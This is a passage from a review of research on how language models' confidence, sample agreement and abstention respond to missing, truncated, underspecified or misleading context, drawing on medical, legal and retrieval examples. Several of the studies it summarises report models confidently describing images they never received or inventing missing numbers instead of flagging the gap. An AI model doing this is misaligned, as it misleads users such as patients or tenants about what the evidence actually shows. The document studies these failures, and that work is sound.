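with negative values set to 0, and the ratio also set to 0 when H₀ is 0. For the theme of Super Bowl 50, the passage reduced the entropy from 1.33 to 0, so the ratio is 1. Across all 400 questions, the full passage removed about 80% of the entropy. Calculating the ratio requires only two sets of samples and no known answers.

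The ratio fails in the biased group. When the model is asked what AFC means, the entropy is 0 both with and without the passage, so the ratio is 0 even though the passage changed every answer from wrong to right. The Denver Broncos question also has a ratio of 0, but the model didn't need the passage to answer it. Comparing the answers with and without the passage would separate the two cases, because only the AFC answers changed. The tenant can't make that comparison, because the software has already lost the page.

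For the 148 questions in the study that depend strongly on the passage, accuracy without it was 0.05 while agreement was 0.52. Much of this contrast follows from how the study selected these questions. It included a question only if the full passage raised accuracy by at least 0.6 and entropy was at least 0.5 without the passage and at most 0.05 with it.

Under these rules, all ten samples gave the same right answer with the full passage, and at most four were right without it. The entropy rule excludes every question on which nine or ten samples agreed without the passage. This leaves out the repeated wrong answers that make agreement most misleading, so the subset's agreement of 0.52 understates the problem. But choosing questions that the model gets wrong without the passage would lower the accuracy of even a perfectly calibrated model.

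Another part of the gap arises because accuracy is measured on single samples, while agreement describes the majority answer. In the A/B/C example, this difference alone gives the calibrated model an agreement of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.46. On an unselected set of questions, a calibrated model with an agreement near 0.5 would be right in roughly a quarter of its single samples, far above 0.05. Overconfidence probably explains some of the remaining difference and selection the rest, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes.

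Van Buuren concludes that entropy reflects missing information better than agreement does. In the subset, however, agreement also responded, falling from 1.0 to 0.52 when the passage was removed. Entropy was only slightly better at predicting accuracy. With partial passages, it explained 24% to 36% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% to 31% for agreement, and the largest gap was 5.7 percentage points. Both measures come from the same ten samples, and both indicate complete certainty when all ten are wrong in the same way. Entropy also isn't a probability, so a score doesn't show how often answers with that score are right.

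Van Buuren suggests that softmax, the step that converts a model's scores into token probabilities, may cause the overconfidence. Softmax can't be the whole cause, because it can represent probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 exactly, and the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be well calibrated also use it. The training objective and a temperature below 1 are more plausible causes, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained GPT-4o-mini to tell how much each contributed.

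### Familiar meanings that hide a missing definition

The AFC example suggests that a model is most likely to repeat a wrong answer when a familiar reading fits the question. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested this with documents that give ordinary words a special meaning. One distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only the reporting clause cannot tell that the word has a narrower meaning than usual, and GPT-5.6-terra wrongly answered that the distributor had to report unauthorised use of a similar name outside the list.

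In a controlled test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked models four-option questions without giving them the definitions. The table shows how often two models were wrong.

| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

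Errors were more common when a familiar word had a new meaning than when the word was invented, although the definition was missing in both cases. On a separate set of questions that stated a word's new meaning, GPT-6-astra followed that meaning 99.8% of the time, so its errors didn't come from an inability to apply definitions.

DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly at temperature 0. It gave the same wrong answer to 93 of those (41%) in all ten samples at temperature 1, so a low temperature can't explain the repetition. A majority vote left 62% of the original errors in place. For common words with a new meaning, disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.56 for detecting errors, barely better than chance. For the other two kinds of term, the signals based on repeated answers did somewhat better, at 0.60 or above.

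Wu and Xiao also tested whether the model could supply the missing information itself. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its own explanation of the term before answering, its accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%, because the explanation corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Giving it the source's definition raised accuracy to 96.6%. The model could therefore answer most of the questions and lacked only the definition.

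Models drafted the answer keys, so the error rates are approximate. In a check of 20 questions from each source, two other models both supported the key for 18 of the made-up questions but only 13 of the real-contract questions. The comparison between kinds of term uses the made-up set, where the keys are more reliable.

*SELD* (2026) studies context compression, in which software shortens a document before a model reads it. It compares answers based on the original text, a version without one decisive sentence, and a control version without a different sentence of equal length. Between 63% and 78% of answers were the same for all three versions, but only 15% to 29% of those matching answers were correct.

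A model may have misread the original text in the same way, so the low accuracy doesn't mean that deleting the sentence caused most of the errors. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, models that had answered correctly with the original text gave the same correct answer without the key sentence on 18% to 22% of questions, either from memory or by guessing. An unchanged answer can mean that the model didn't need the sentence or never used it properly.

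### Complete, open-ended and underspecified versions of one question

When questions differ in both subject and missing context, either could explain a difference in a model's uncertainty. To separate these effects, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 matched sets of three questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers, and the third lacks a detail that the user would have to supply.

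A question about the English Civil War, for example, became "Name one of the two main factions", which accepts either side. The researchers created underspecified questions by replacing a name or place with a vague phrase such as "that region". GPT-5 drafted the questions, and annotators checked and often rewrote them. They kept an underspecified question only if no reading was clearly more likely than the others, so no single answer warranted high confidence.

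The researchers tested 16 uncertainty measures on four open models and GPT-4.1. The table shows scores for four of the measures, averaged over the five models. As in the beam-search tests, scores run from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (ideal). The researchers counted any direct answer to an underspecified question as wrong.

| Measure | Single-answer questions | Questions with several valid answers | Single-answer and underspecified questions mixed |
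|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Average similarity among samples | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| CoCoA | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 |

All 16 measures did worse on average in both harder settings, but for opposite reasons. When several answers are valid, measured uncertainty is too high, because a model that has learned N equally likely answers gives each a probability of only 1/N. But some measures improved slightly in this setting for the two smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families. Goloburda and colleagues suggest these models may have learned only one of the valid answers and so repeat it.

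When a question is missing a detail, measured uncertainty is too low. The models usually settled on one reading of the question and answered it consistently. Their uncertainty was lower for these answers than for wrong answers to complete questions, even though no answer to an underspecified question deserved confidence. Because the comparison is with wrong answers only, it doesn't mean that removing context made the models more certain.

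Some warning signal remained, especially in GPT-4.1. The AUROC of its semantic entropy fell only slightly, from 0.731 on single-answer questions to 0.715 on the mixed set. The AUROC of the similarity among its samples fell further, from 0.730 to 0.648. Repeated sampling can therefore still help find underspecified questions, but how much it helps depends on the model and on how the samples are compared.

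The models' replies almost never included a request for the missing detail. Three models never produced one, and the highest rate was 3.5%, for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it called for a one-sentence reply containing only the answer. A chat assistant without that instruction may request missing details more often.

The main tests didn't include reasoning models. Goloburda and colleagues ran a smaller check with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, but could use only five of the measures because token probabilities weren't available for these models. When underspecified questions were added, the score for average similarity fell from 0.690 to 0.397 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.623 to 0.202 for GPT-5.6. The problem therefore also occurs in newer models. All the models in the study are post-trained, so the results don't show whether base models would spread their answers more widely.

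### Documents stripped of their evidence

The tenant's software cut off the end of a document without warning. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) examines the same fault in Laya, a model that reads a question, a list of options and a text in a single pass and returns a probability for each option. Unlike a chat model, it doesn't write anything. The released version reads at most 512 tokens in total and ignores the rest. The researchers placed a short passage that determined the answer at different points in long artificial documents, so that it sometimes fell beyond the limit.

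When the whole passage was beyond the limit, the released version of Laya was right 26.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing (27.0%). Its average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it had read the passage, and confidence distinguished the two cases no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). In documents with no decisive passage, it gave the same answer to a question about sentiment 90.7% of the time. A version trained further on short texts did so every time. Because Laya doesn't draw samples, these figures measure repetition across documents, not across repeated runs of one prompt.

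If Laya had always repeated the most common correct answer to each question, it would have been right 35.6% of the time, nine percentage points more often than it was. The fixed model in the A/B/C example chooses the answer most likely to be right, but a model can also repeat a default answer that has little to do with how often each answer is correct.

The released version also read long documents poorly. Its accuracy was only 38.5% when the passage was visible, which could partly explain why its confidence didn't change. A version trained on long documents gives a clearer test. It was right 68.4% of the time with the passage and 27.2% without it, but its average confidence fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. A user who accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 would have accepted 59% of the answers given without the passage, and 65% of those would have been wrong.

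Khan and T trained this version with a loss on its probabilities, so a reward for correctness alone is unlikely to explain its overconfidence. Nearly all of its training texts fit within the limit and included the decisive passage, so it had little opportunity to learn how confident it should be when the passage is absent.

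## Stated confidence and abstention when information is missing

The tenant can ask the model how sure it is of "30 days", but the reply helps only if the stated confidence is lower when page six is missing. It would be better for the model to decline to answer and point out that the text contains no notice clause. In two small tests, stated confidence fell about as much as accuracy, or more, when part of the evidence was missing. Abstention is far less dependable, since some models never decline and others nearly always do, depending on the prompt and the kind of question.

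### How far confidence should fall

Losing evidence doesn't always call for less confidence. If a model is right on 80% of questions with all the evidence and on 75% with some of it removed, its average confidence should fall by five points, however much the researcher took away. A simple check is to compare

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

before and after the removal. If it rises, the model has not allowed for the loss. Because this is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

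In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) showed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still frames from short videos and asked it 300 questions with five options each. The model gave a confidence with every answer and could abstain. It usually saw 15 to 18 frames in the full condition and six in the reduced ones. Removing two thirds of the frames changed its stated confidence by less than 6%. Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't recognise when its evidence is insufficient.

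This conclusion assumes that confidence should fall roughly in proportion to the number of frames. But neighbouring frames contain much of the same information, as Ortiz acknowledges, and accuracy fell by less than four points.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18, whole video | 76.4% | 81.8% | 5.4 |
| 6, whole video | 72.6% | 78.6% | 6.0 |
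| 6, first half only | 74.3% | 79.2% | 4.9 |
| 6, second half only | 74.7% | 80.0% | 5.3 |

Overconfidence hardly changed when the model was given six frames instead of all of them. On the questions with valid answers from both ways of measuring confidence, the share of answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 fell from 64% to 55%, and the error rate of those answers was almost the same (9.0% with all the frames, 8.8% with six). Fewer answers had high confidence, but they were about as reliable as before, as expected of a calibrated score.

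Other results from the same test are less reassuring. In a separate run, Ortiz asked for a single letter and read the token probability of the chosen option. With frames from the first half only, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability only from 0.871 to 0.861, so overconfidence nearly doubled. Stated confidence also did not adjust to the missing frames on descriptive questions, such as where a scene takes place. At a threshold of 0.71, the model answered 81 of these 100 questions in both conditions, but its errors rose from 6 to 11. On questions about the order of events, it answered fewer (40 instead of 53) and its errors fell from 9 to 3. These counts are small, but they suggest that the steady average hides opposite changes on different types of question.

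### Clinical cases with details left out

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) varied the evidence more systematically. Nazzal wrote 45 short cases, each about an older patient whose memory problems were caused by either probable Alzheimer-type decline or depression. Some cases left out something a doctor would want, such as a relative's account or cognitive test results. GPT-4.1 nano read each case in three prompt formats. It chose a diagnosis, stated its confidence, and indicated whether it needed more information.

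Missing information lowered the model's stated confidence by 4.8 points after adjustment for the strength of the evidence and the prompt format, and by more without the adjustment. In cases with a right answer, average confidence fell from 84% when the evidence was clear to 73% when some was missing, while accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. Confidence therefore fell more than accuracy, and the model was underconfident in both conditions. In all 45 trials with missing information, it correctly judged whether it needed more.

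After a similar adjustment, confidence was 5.2 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, which suggests that confidence reflected more than the strength of the case description. But the model made only seven errors in 108 trials, five of them in one group of cases with conflicting evidence, so this estimate is based on very little data. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same cases, but its confidence still varied with the quality of the information.

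The setting was also favourable to the model, which had only two diagnoses to choose between. Nazzal built the cases partly from what the study calls missing-information cues. If those cues stated that a test result was unavailable, recognising the gap was easier than noticing that the text of a lease stops too early.

### Removing the right answer

A larger medical test appears to contradict these results. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions.

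The researchers first added warnings of increasing strength to the prompt, the strongest being that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-5's average confidence went from 80.9% without a warning to 79.8% with the strongest one, and the researchers treat such small changes as a failure to take uncertainty into account. But the warning removed nothing from the question, and GPT-5's accuracy was 82.8% without it and 83.6% with it, so nearly unchanged confidence was the correct response. The warnings had some effect on the more overconfident GPT-4o mini, whose share of wrong answers with high confidence fell from 24.8% to 16.2%.

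In the main experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing this option as a correct abstention and choosing any other as an error. The table leaves out the fifth model, Llama 3 8B, because its published figures are inconsistent, with a higher rate of confident errors than of all errors.

| Model | Abstained | Mean stated confidence, before and after | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
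|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 81% → 69% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 91% → 86% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 90% → 87% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 99% → 100% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made less than half as many confident errors. When GPT-5 picked a wrong option, its stated confidence was above 0.8 in 23% of cases, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore looks safer for someone who acts on every answer that isn't an abstention, while GPT-5 looks safer for someone who acts only on answers with high stated confidence.

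The abstention rates are hard to interpret because deleting the correct option doesn't remove any clinical information. Suppose a question asks which nerve controls the diaphragm, and the phrenic nerve is no longer among the options. A student who knows the answer has all the information needed and would want to choose "none of the above". "Insufficient information" is strictly false, and so is every other option. A model that doesn't choose "insufficient information" may be reading the words literally. The experiment measures how models handle a faulty question, and provides little evidence about whether they notice that a patient's test result is missing.

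This objection applies less to the confidence figures. Every remaining medical option was wrong, so no wording of the abstention option could justify a confidence above 0.8 in one of them. GPT-5 had answered 83% of the original questions correctly, so it could have rejected most of the remaining options, yet its average confidence fell by only 12 points. That average includes cases where it chose "insufficient information", perhaps with high confidence, so the rate of confident errors is the clearer measure.

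### Questions about an image that isn't there

In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about medical images but withheld the images, which removed information while leaving the questions intact. They tested seven vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on three question sets. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen answer, so the results don't show how confident the models would have said they were.

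| Image supplied | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 76.2% | 87.1% | 10.9 |
| None | 54.4% | 79.0% | 24.6 |
| A black rectangle | 54.0% | 79.4% | 25.4 |
| A random medical image | 56.0% | 90.1% | 34.1 |

Without the image, the models were right only slightly more often than a coin toss would be. Their accuracy fell by 22 points, but their confidence fell by only 8. A mismatched image was worse than none, because it made the models more confident than the right image did. Repeated sampling also did little to reveal errors. Even with the right image, semantic entropy detected them with an AUROC of only 0.555.

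Chat models often go further and describe an image they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, without attaching any image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested described visual details, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions typical of benchmarks, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

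A model can invent a description of a missing image and still answer the question correctly. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images or videos. On one set of medical questions, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 44% without them, while random guessing would score 20%. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. It outscored the leading models and human radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark, so many of the answers must be predictable from the wording of the questions.

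Some confidence without an image is therefore warranted on these benchmarks, but not when a real patient's image fails to upload, because real patients' questions don't share a benchmark's hidden patterns. If there is no X-ray, a statement that the X-ray shows a fracture is false, even if the patient has a fracture.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain the failure by what the models are trained on. They start with the question of how much a model loses in training by ignoring images:

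extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image),

where H is the average uncertainty that remains, measured as entropy. If the question alone makes one of two answers 90% likely and the image settles the matter, ignoring the image costs only 0.33. At 99% it costs 0.06. Training therefore gives a model little reason to look at the image when questions are predictable.

This accounts for ignoring images but not for overconfidence, since a model that had learned the 90% figure would report 90%. The second part of the explanation covers that. The training data contain no questions with absent or mismatched images, so nothing teaches a model how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap with the images that usually go with such a question:

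P(answer | no image) = Σ P(answer | image v) × P(image v | question), summed over the possible images.

If the probabilities were accurate, this average would be exactly the warranted confidence. The researchers argue that in practice the result is close to the answer for the single most likely image, and this causes the excess confidence. A survey analyst makes the same mistake by filling a gap with one typical value and then treating it as an observation.

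Nobody has observed this process inside a model, and one result doesn't quite fit the explanation. When asked 200 times to diagnose the same missing image, Gemini 3 Pro gave a range of diagnoses in each of five medical fields, so it can't have imagined the same image every time. But experiments do support the part about training data. After Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline questions with blank or wrong images, the models' answers treated such images as valid in 3–18% of cases, compared with 45–88% before. However, across repeated training runs, one model also declined 4–25% of questions that had the right image.

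### Whether a model declines

Without such training, models differ widely in how they treat a missing image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. With no image, Google's Gemma 4 26B declined to answer every time, while Qwen3-VL 32B answered anyway and reproduced 64% of the correct answers it had given with the image. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) ran a similar test with everyday scenes, and *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the lesion in 200 skin photographs.

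| What the model received | Model | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray question, no image | Gemma 4 26B | 100% |
| The same, with a photograph of a cat | Gemma 4 26B | 86% |
| The same, with random noise | Gemma 4 26B | 45% |
| Spatial question about a scene, no image | Gemma 4 31B | 98% |
| Counting question about a scene, no image | Gemma 4 31B | 3% |
| Either kind of scene question, no image | Qwen3-VL 32B | 0% |
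| Skin photograph with the lesion covered | MedGemma 4B | 12% |
| The same, when told to describe the image first | MedGemma 4B | 72% |

When the image is missing, the same model can decline almost every question of one kind and answer almost every question of another. Declining reliably in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will do so in the next. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar split between models. When the breast scan was blank, missing or replaced by an unrelated photograph, two of the four models often chose "none of the above". A third did so only for the unrelated photograph, and the fourth hardly ever did.

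Just asking a model for a confidence score can change how often it declines to answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered image-based science questions so that the answer could no longer be determined, for instance by masking part of a diagram. The prompt allowed models to say that they didn't know.

| Prompt | GPT-5: declined unanswerable | GPT-5: right on answerable | Claude Sonnet 4.5: declined unanswerable | Claude Sonnet 4.5: right on answerable |
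|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a brief explanation | 4.9% | 68.3% | 1.2% | 60.7% |
| Also rate confidence from 1 to 5 | 39.0% | 62.8% | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| Answer, with a warning about the consequences of errors | 37.2% | 61.8% | 41.7% | 59.7% |

The models could evidently detect many of the gaps but didn't act on them when simply asked for an answer. Abstentions rose much more than correct answers fell. Madhusudhan and colleagues also report that models tend to abstain when evidence is absent and to work around it when it is degraded. The tenant's truncated lease resembles the degraded case.

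### Abstention and reasoning models

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, is the broadest test of abstention and uses only text. Its 20 question sets contain more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. In one, the model must work out how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight. A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds a caveat or points out what is missing, even if it doesn't refuse outright. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

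The 20 models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, recognised that nearly all the questions in one set had no known answer, but they almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details missing. Model size made practically no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24%. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science problems from which the researchers had deleted everything before the final question. Letting one of the reasoning models, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The result for OpenAI's o1 was mixed. The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but they then gave a definite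 answer, sometimes after inventing the missing numbers.

A reward for correct answers would produce this pattern, because a guess sometimes earns the reward and an abstention never does, but it can't be the whole cause. The researchers followed Tülu 3, an open model, through each stage of post-training. The final stage, which rewards correct answers, reduced abstention. But on questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply when the model was trained to imitate example answers, before any reward was involved. The researchers suggest that the examples included too few incomplete questions, much as Ahmed and colleagues do for images.

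Later studies found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions and found that the gap between answering well and abstaining well was clearly larger in the reasoning models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models controlling a robot would reject impossible or unclear instructions, and GPT-5.4 abstained less often when set to reason more. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the instruction referred to an object that wasn't there, but 2.6% when it could have meant any of several objects. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current rates may differ.

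*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems even when they fail to abstain. This agrees with the doubts that Kirichenko and colleagues found in models' written reasoning, and with the effect of asking for a confidence score. Instructions can get models to use some of this information. Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) listing when a model shouldn't answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often when they should, with little increase in needless abstentions.

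## Confidence when the context is misleading, contradictory or padded

Suppose the tenant's software swaps page six for the same page of another tenant's lease instead of losing it. The new page gives a notice period of 30 days, which is wrong for this tenant. The model no longer has to guess, because the text contains an answer. All ten samples are based on that same answer, so wrong material can produce more agreement than missing material does. The model can detect the error only if something else contradicts the page, such as knowledge from training, another passage, or a different address at the top.

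### What agreement measures when every sample reads the same text

If a model's samples repeat the answer in a passage 95% of the time, whether the passage is right or wrong, agreement among the samples is about 95%. Agreement then measures how strongly the passage influences the model, and the warranted confidence in the repeated answer is the share of such passages that are right.

Agreement is more informative if the model repeats wrong passages less readily than right ones. When ten samples all repeat the passage's answer,

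odds that the passage is right = π / (1 − π) × (f_right / f_wrong)^10,

where π is the share of similar passages that are right. Suppose π is 0.5 and f_right is 0.95. If f_wrong is 0.70, ten matching answers raise the probability that the passage is right from 50% to 95%. If f_wrong is 0.93, they raise it only to 55%. The formula assumes that f_wrong is the same for every wrong passage. If it varies, ten matching answers are worth less.

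A passage that only adds noise contains no candidate answer, so the errors it causes should differ from one another. The lower agreement between answers would then be a warning to the user.

### A fact removed and a fact replaced

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, compared missing and wrong context directly. They asked two models questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database, and supplied a list of relevant facts with each question. In one version they removed a fact needed for the answer, and in another they replaced the answer in the list with a wrong one. The prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge and warned that neither that knowledge nor the list was automatically reliable. The table covers only questions that each model answered correctly without a list.

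| Model | Change to the list | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | Fact removed | 66.2% | 2.4% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Answer replaced | 8.2% | 72.4% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fact removed | 68.3% | 5.7% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer replaced | 12.0% | 19.9% | 68.2% |

A wrong fact was far more harmful than a missing one. Accuracy fell to similar levels in both models, but Qwen mostly copied the error while Llama mostly abstained, which is much safer for the user.

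Both models knew these answers, so they could have detected the fault, but permission to use their own knowledge had not been enough to make them use it. In 101 of the 675 lists with a replaced answer, the replacement was an absurd one, George Washington, which the software that built the lists used as a default. Qwen did slightly worse on those lists than on the others. Pham Van and Tran then asked the models to write down what they knew about the listed facts before answering. In one check, these notes marked the false fact as wrong in 78% of cases. A system that used the notes, each with an estimate of its reliability, answered 67% of the known questions correctly with Qwen and 32% with Llama.

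Repeated sampling was a poor substitute. The next table compares a single answer with a method in which the model picks the most consistent of several sampled answers. Each score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly.

| List of facts | Qwen, single | Qwen, sampled | Llama, single | Llama, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.5 | 71.6 | 55.7 | 61.8 |
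| Fact removed | 37.3 | 45.9 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Right and wrong answers both present | 46.5 | 57.2 | 41.8 | 49.2 |
| Only the wrong answer present | −63.9 | −56.9 | −19.1 | −35.6 |

Sampling helped both models when the list contradicted itself. When the list held only the wrong answer, sampling helped Qwen a little and made Llama considerably worse, possibly because the selection favoured answers over abstentions.

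A user might instead compare a model's output with and without the passage. AdaCAD, an existing method, measures how much the next-token probabilities differ between the two. For Llama, the average difference was 0.335 with wrong lists and 0.284 with correct ones, which makes it a weak detector of wrong lists (AUROC 0.60). Among the wrong lists, the difference was nearly the same when Llama's own answer was right (0.345) as when it was wrong (0.343), so it did not indicate which source to believe.

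AdaCAD gives the context more weight when the model's predictions with and without it differ greatly. On questions that Llama could answer unaided, this raised the share of wrong answers from 20% to 70% when it was given wrong lists. Van Buuren's resolution ratio has the same limitation, since it is 1 for any passage that removes all variation, whether the passage is helpful or wrong.

How much to trust the context therefore depends on how often it is right. For any fixed method,

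expected score = π × score with right lists + (1 − π) × score with wrong lists.

Qwen's single answer from the list scores 70.5 when the list is right and −63.9 when it is wrong. Astute RAG, a method that relies more on the model's memory, scores 40.1 and −8.4. The single answer therefore does better on average only if more than about 65% of the lists are right, and repeated samples on one question can't show what that share is.

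### Certainty about a misleading passage

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, examined how confident models are in individual tokens when the context is misleading. In their opening example, they asked Qwen2.5 7B who the president of the United States was. With no context, the most likely first token was about 115 times as probable as the second most likely. When the context falsely stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, that ratio rose to more than 500,000.

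The main experiment used questions with supporting passages, which GPT-4.1 mini rewrote to create misleading versions with plausible errors. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times with no passage, the correct passage or the misleading one. The share of correct answers per question was most often close to 1 with the correct passage and close to 0 with the misleading one. Without a passage, it was more spread out.

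Zhou and colleagues calculated uncertainty from the model's raw scores, before their conversion into probabilities:

uncertainty = K / Σ (a_k + 1),

where a_k is the score of the k-th most likely token and the sum covers the top K tokens. They then looked at questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly got wrong with a misleading one. On these questions the model had the knowledge to notice a conflict, so its uncertainty should have risen. Instead it stayed low or fell in all three models, most clearly in Gemma 3 12B.

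The uncertainty measure has two weaknesses. The comparison used the most certain tokens in each answer, which may be words copied from the passage. The measure also uses raw scores rather than probabilities, so adding 10 to every score would lower the measured uncertainty without changing the model's probabilities. The fall in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than the exact change in uncertainty.

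The researchers also trained probes on the models' internal activity. Averaged over the three models, a probe that combined several tokens had an AUROC of 0.74 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.58 for token probability. The figures were 0.77 and 0.69 on mathematics, but almost equal on TriviaQA, at 0.79 and 0.78. The models answered from memory in this comparison, so it doesn't show that probes can detect errors caused by a misleading passage.

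### Radiology questions with good, retrieved and conflicting evidence

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 open models on 200 written radiology questions with four or five options. They measured confidence by repeated sampling, with 20 samples per question for most models:

confidence = 1 − response entropy / ln(m + 1),

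where m is the number of options and the extra 1 allows for an unusable reply. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm ("high-risk") and which directly supported an unsafe decision ("unsafe"). The researchers counted an answer as dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, carried either label and had a confidence of at least 0.80. On a four-option question, at least 19 of the 20 samples must match to reach that threshold.

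| Text supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same, plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As many retrieved passages as fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

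The radiologist wrote the explanations knowing the right answers, so the second row is an upper limit that a real system is unlikely to reach. The third row, which the researchers call conflicting evidence, is a mild test because the models still had the full explanation and could use it to reject the added sentence, which they usually did. The rise in dangerous overconfidence amounts to between one and two questions per model. The added sentence could point towards a particular wrong option, unlike the general warnings that left GPT-5's confidence almost unchanged in the medical test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues.

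The retrieved material came from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. The multi-step report raised accuracy by almost five points over no text at all, but average dangerous overconfidence stayed at 8.0%, rising in 18 of the 34 models and falling in 14. Average confidence in wrong answers rose from 86.8% to 90.6%. Some reports may have favoured a wrong option, which would raise confidence in it because every sample used the same report, but the comparison doesn't establish that cause.

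Filling the prompt with retrieved passages instead lowered confidence in wrong answers from 86.8% to 79.4%, while accuracy was about the same as with no text. The extra text acted more like noise, and the greater scatter in the answers gave some warning of errors.

In a separate experiment, eight of the models answered once at temperature 0 and then by majority vote, usually over 20 samples at temperature 0.7.

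| Text supplied | Accuracy, single → vote | High-risk errors, single → vote | Dangerous overconfidence after vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% → 80.0% | 9.4% → 9.1% | 6.9% |
| Passages from a single search | 80.8% → 81.2% | 7.4% → 6.9% | 4.8% |
| Explanation plus distracting sentence | 94.5% → 94.6% | 2.8% → 2.8% | 2.2% |

Voting slightly improved accuracy and removed a few high-risk errors when the models had no text or retrieved passages. The rate of unsafe answers barely changed, staying at about 1% or less. Roughly three quarters of the high-risk errors that remained after the vote also counted as dangerously overconfident, so disagreement among samples would rarely have exposed them.

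Giving different models the same text can also make them choose the same wrong answer. Wind and colleagues combined the votes of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1. Without any text, the group was wrong on 29 questions, and all three models chose the same wrong option on 14 of them. With passages from a single search, the group was wrong on 26 questions, but all three models chose the same wrong option on 18 of them. These counts are small, and unanimous errors became less common in a group of three Qwen models.

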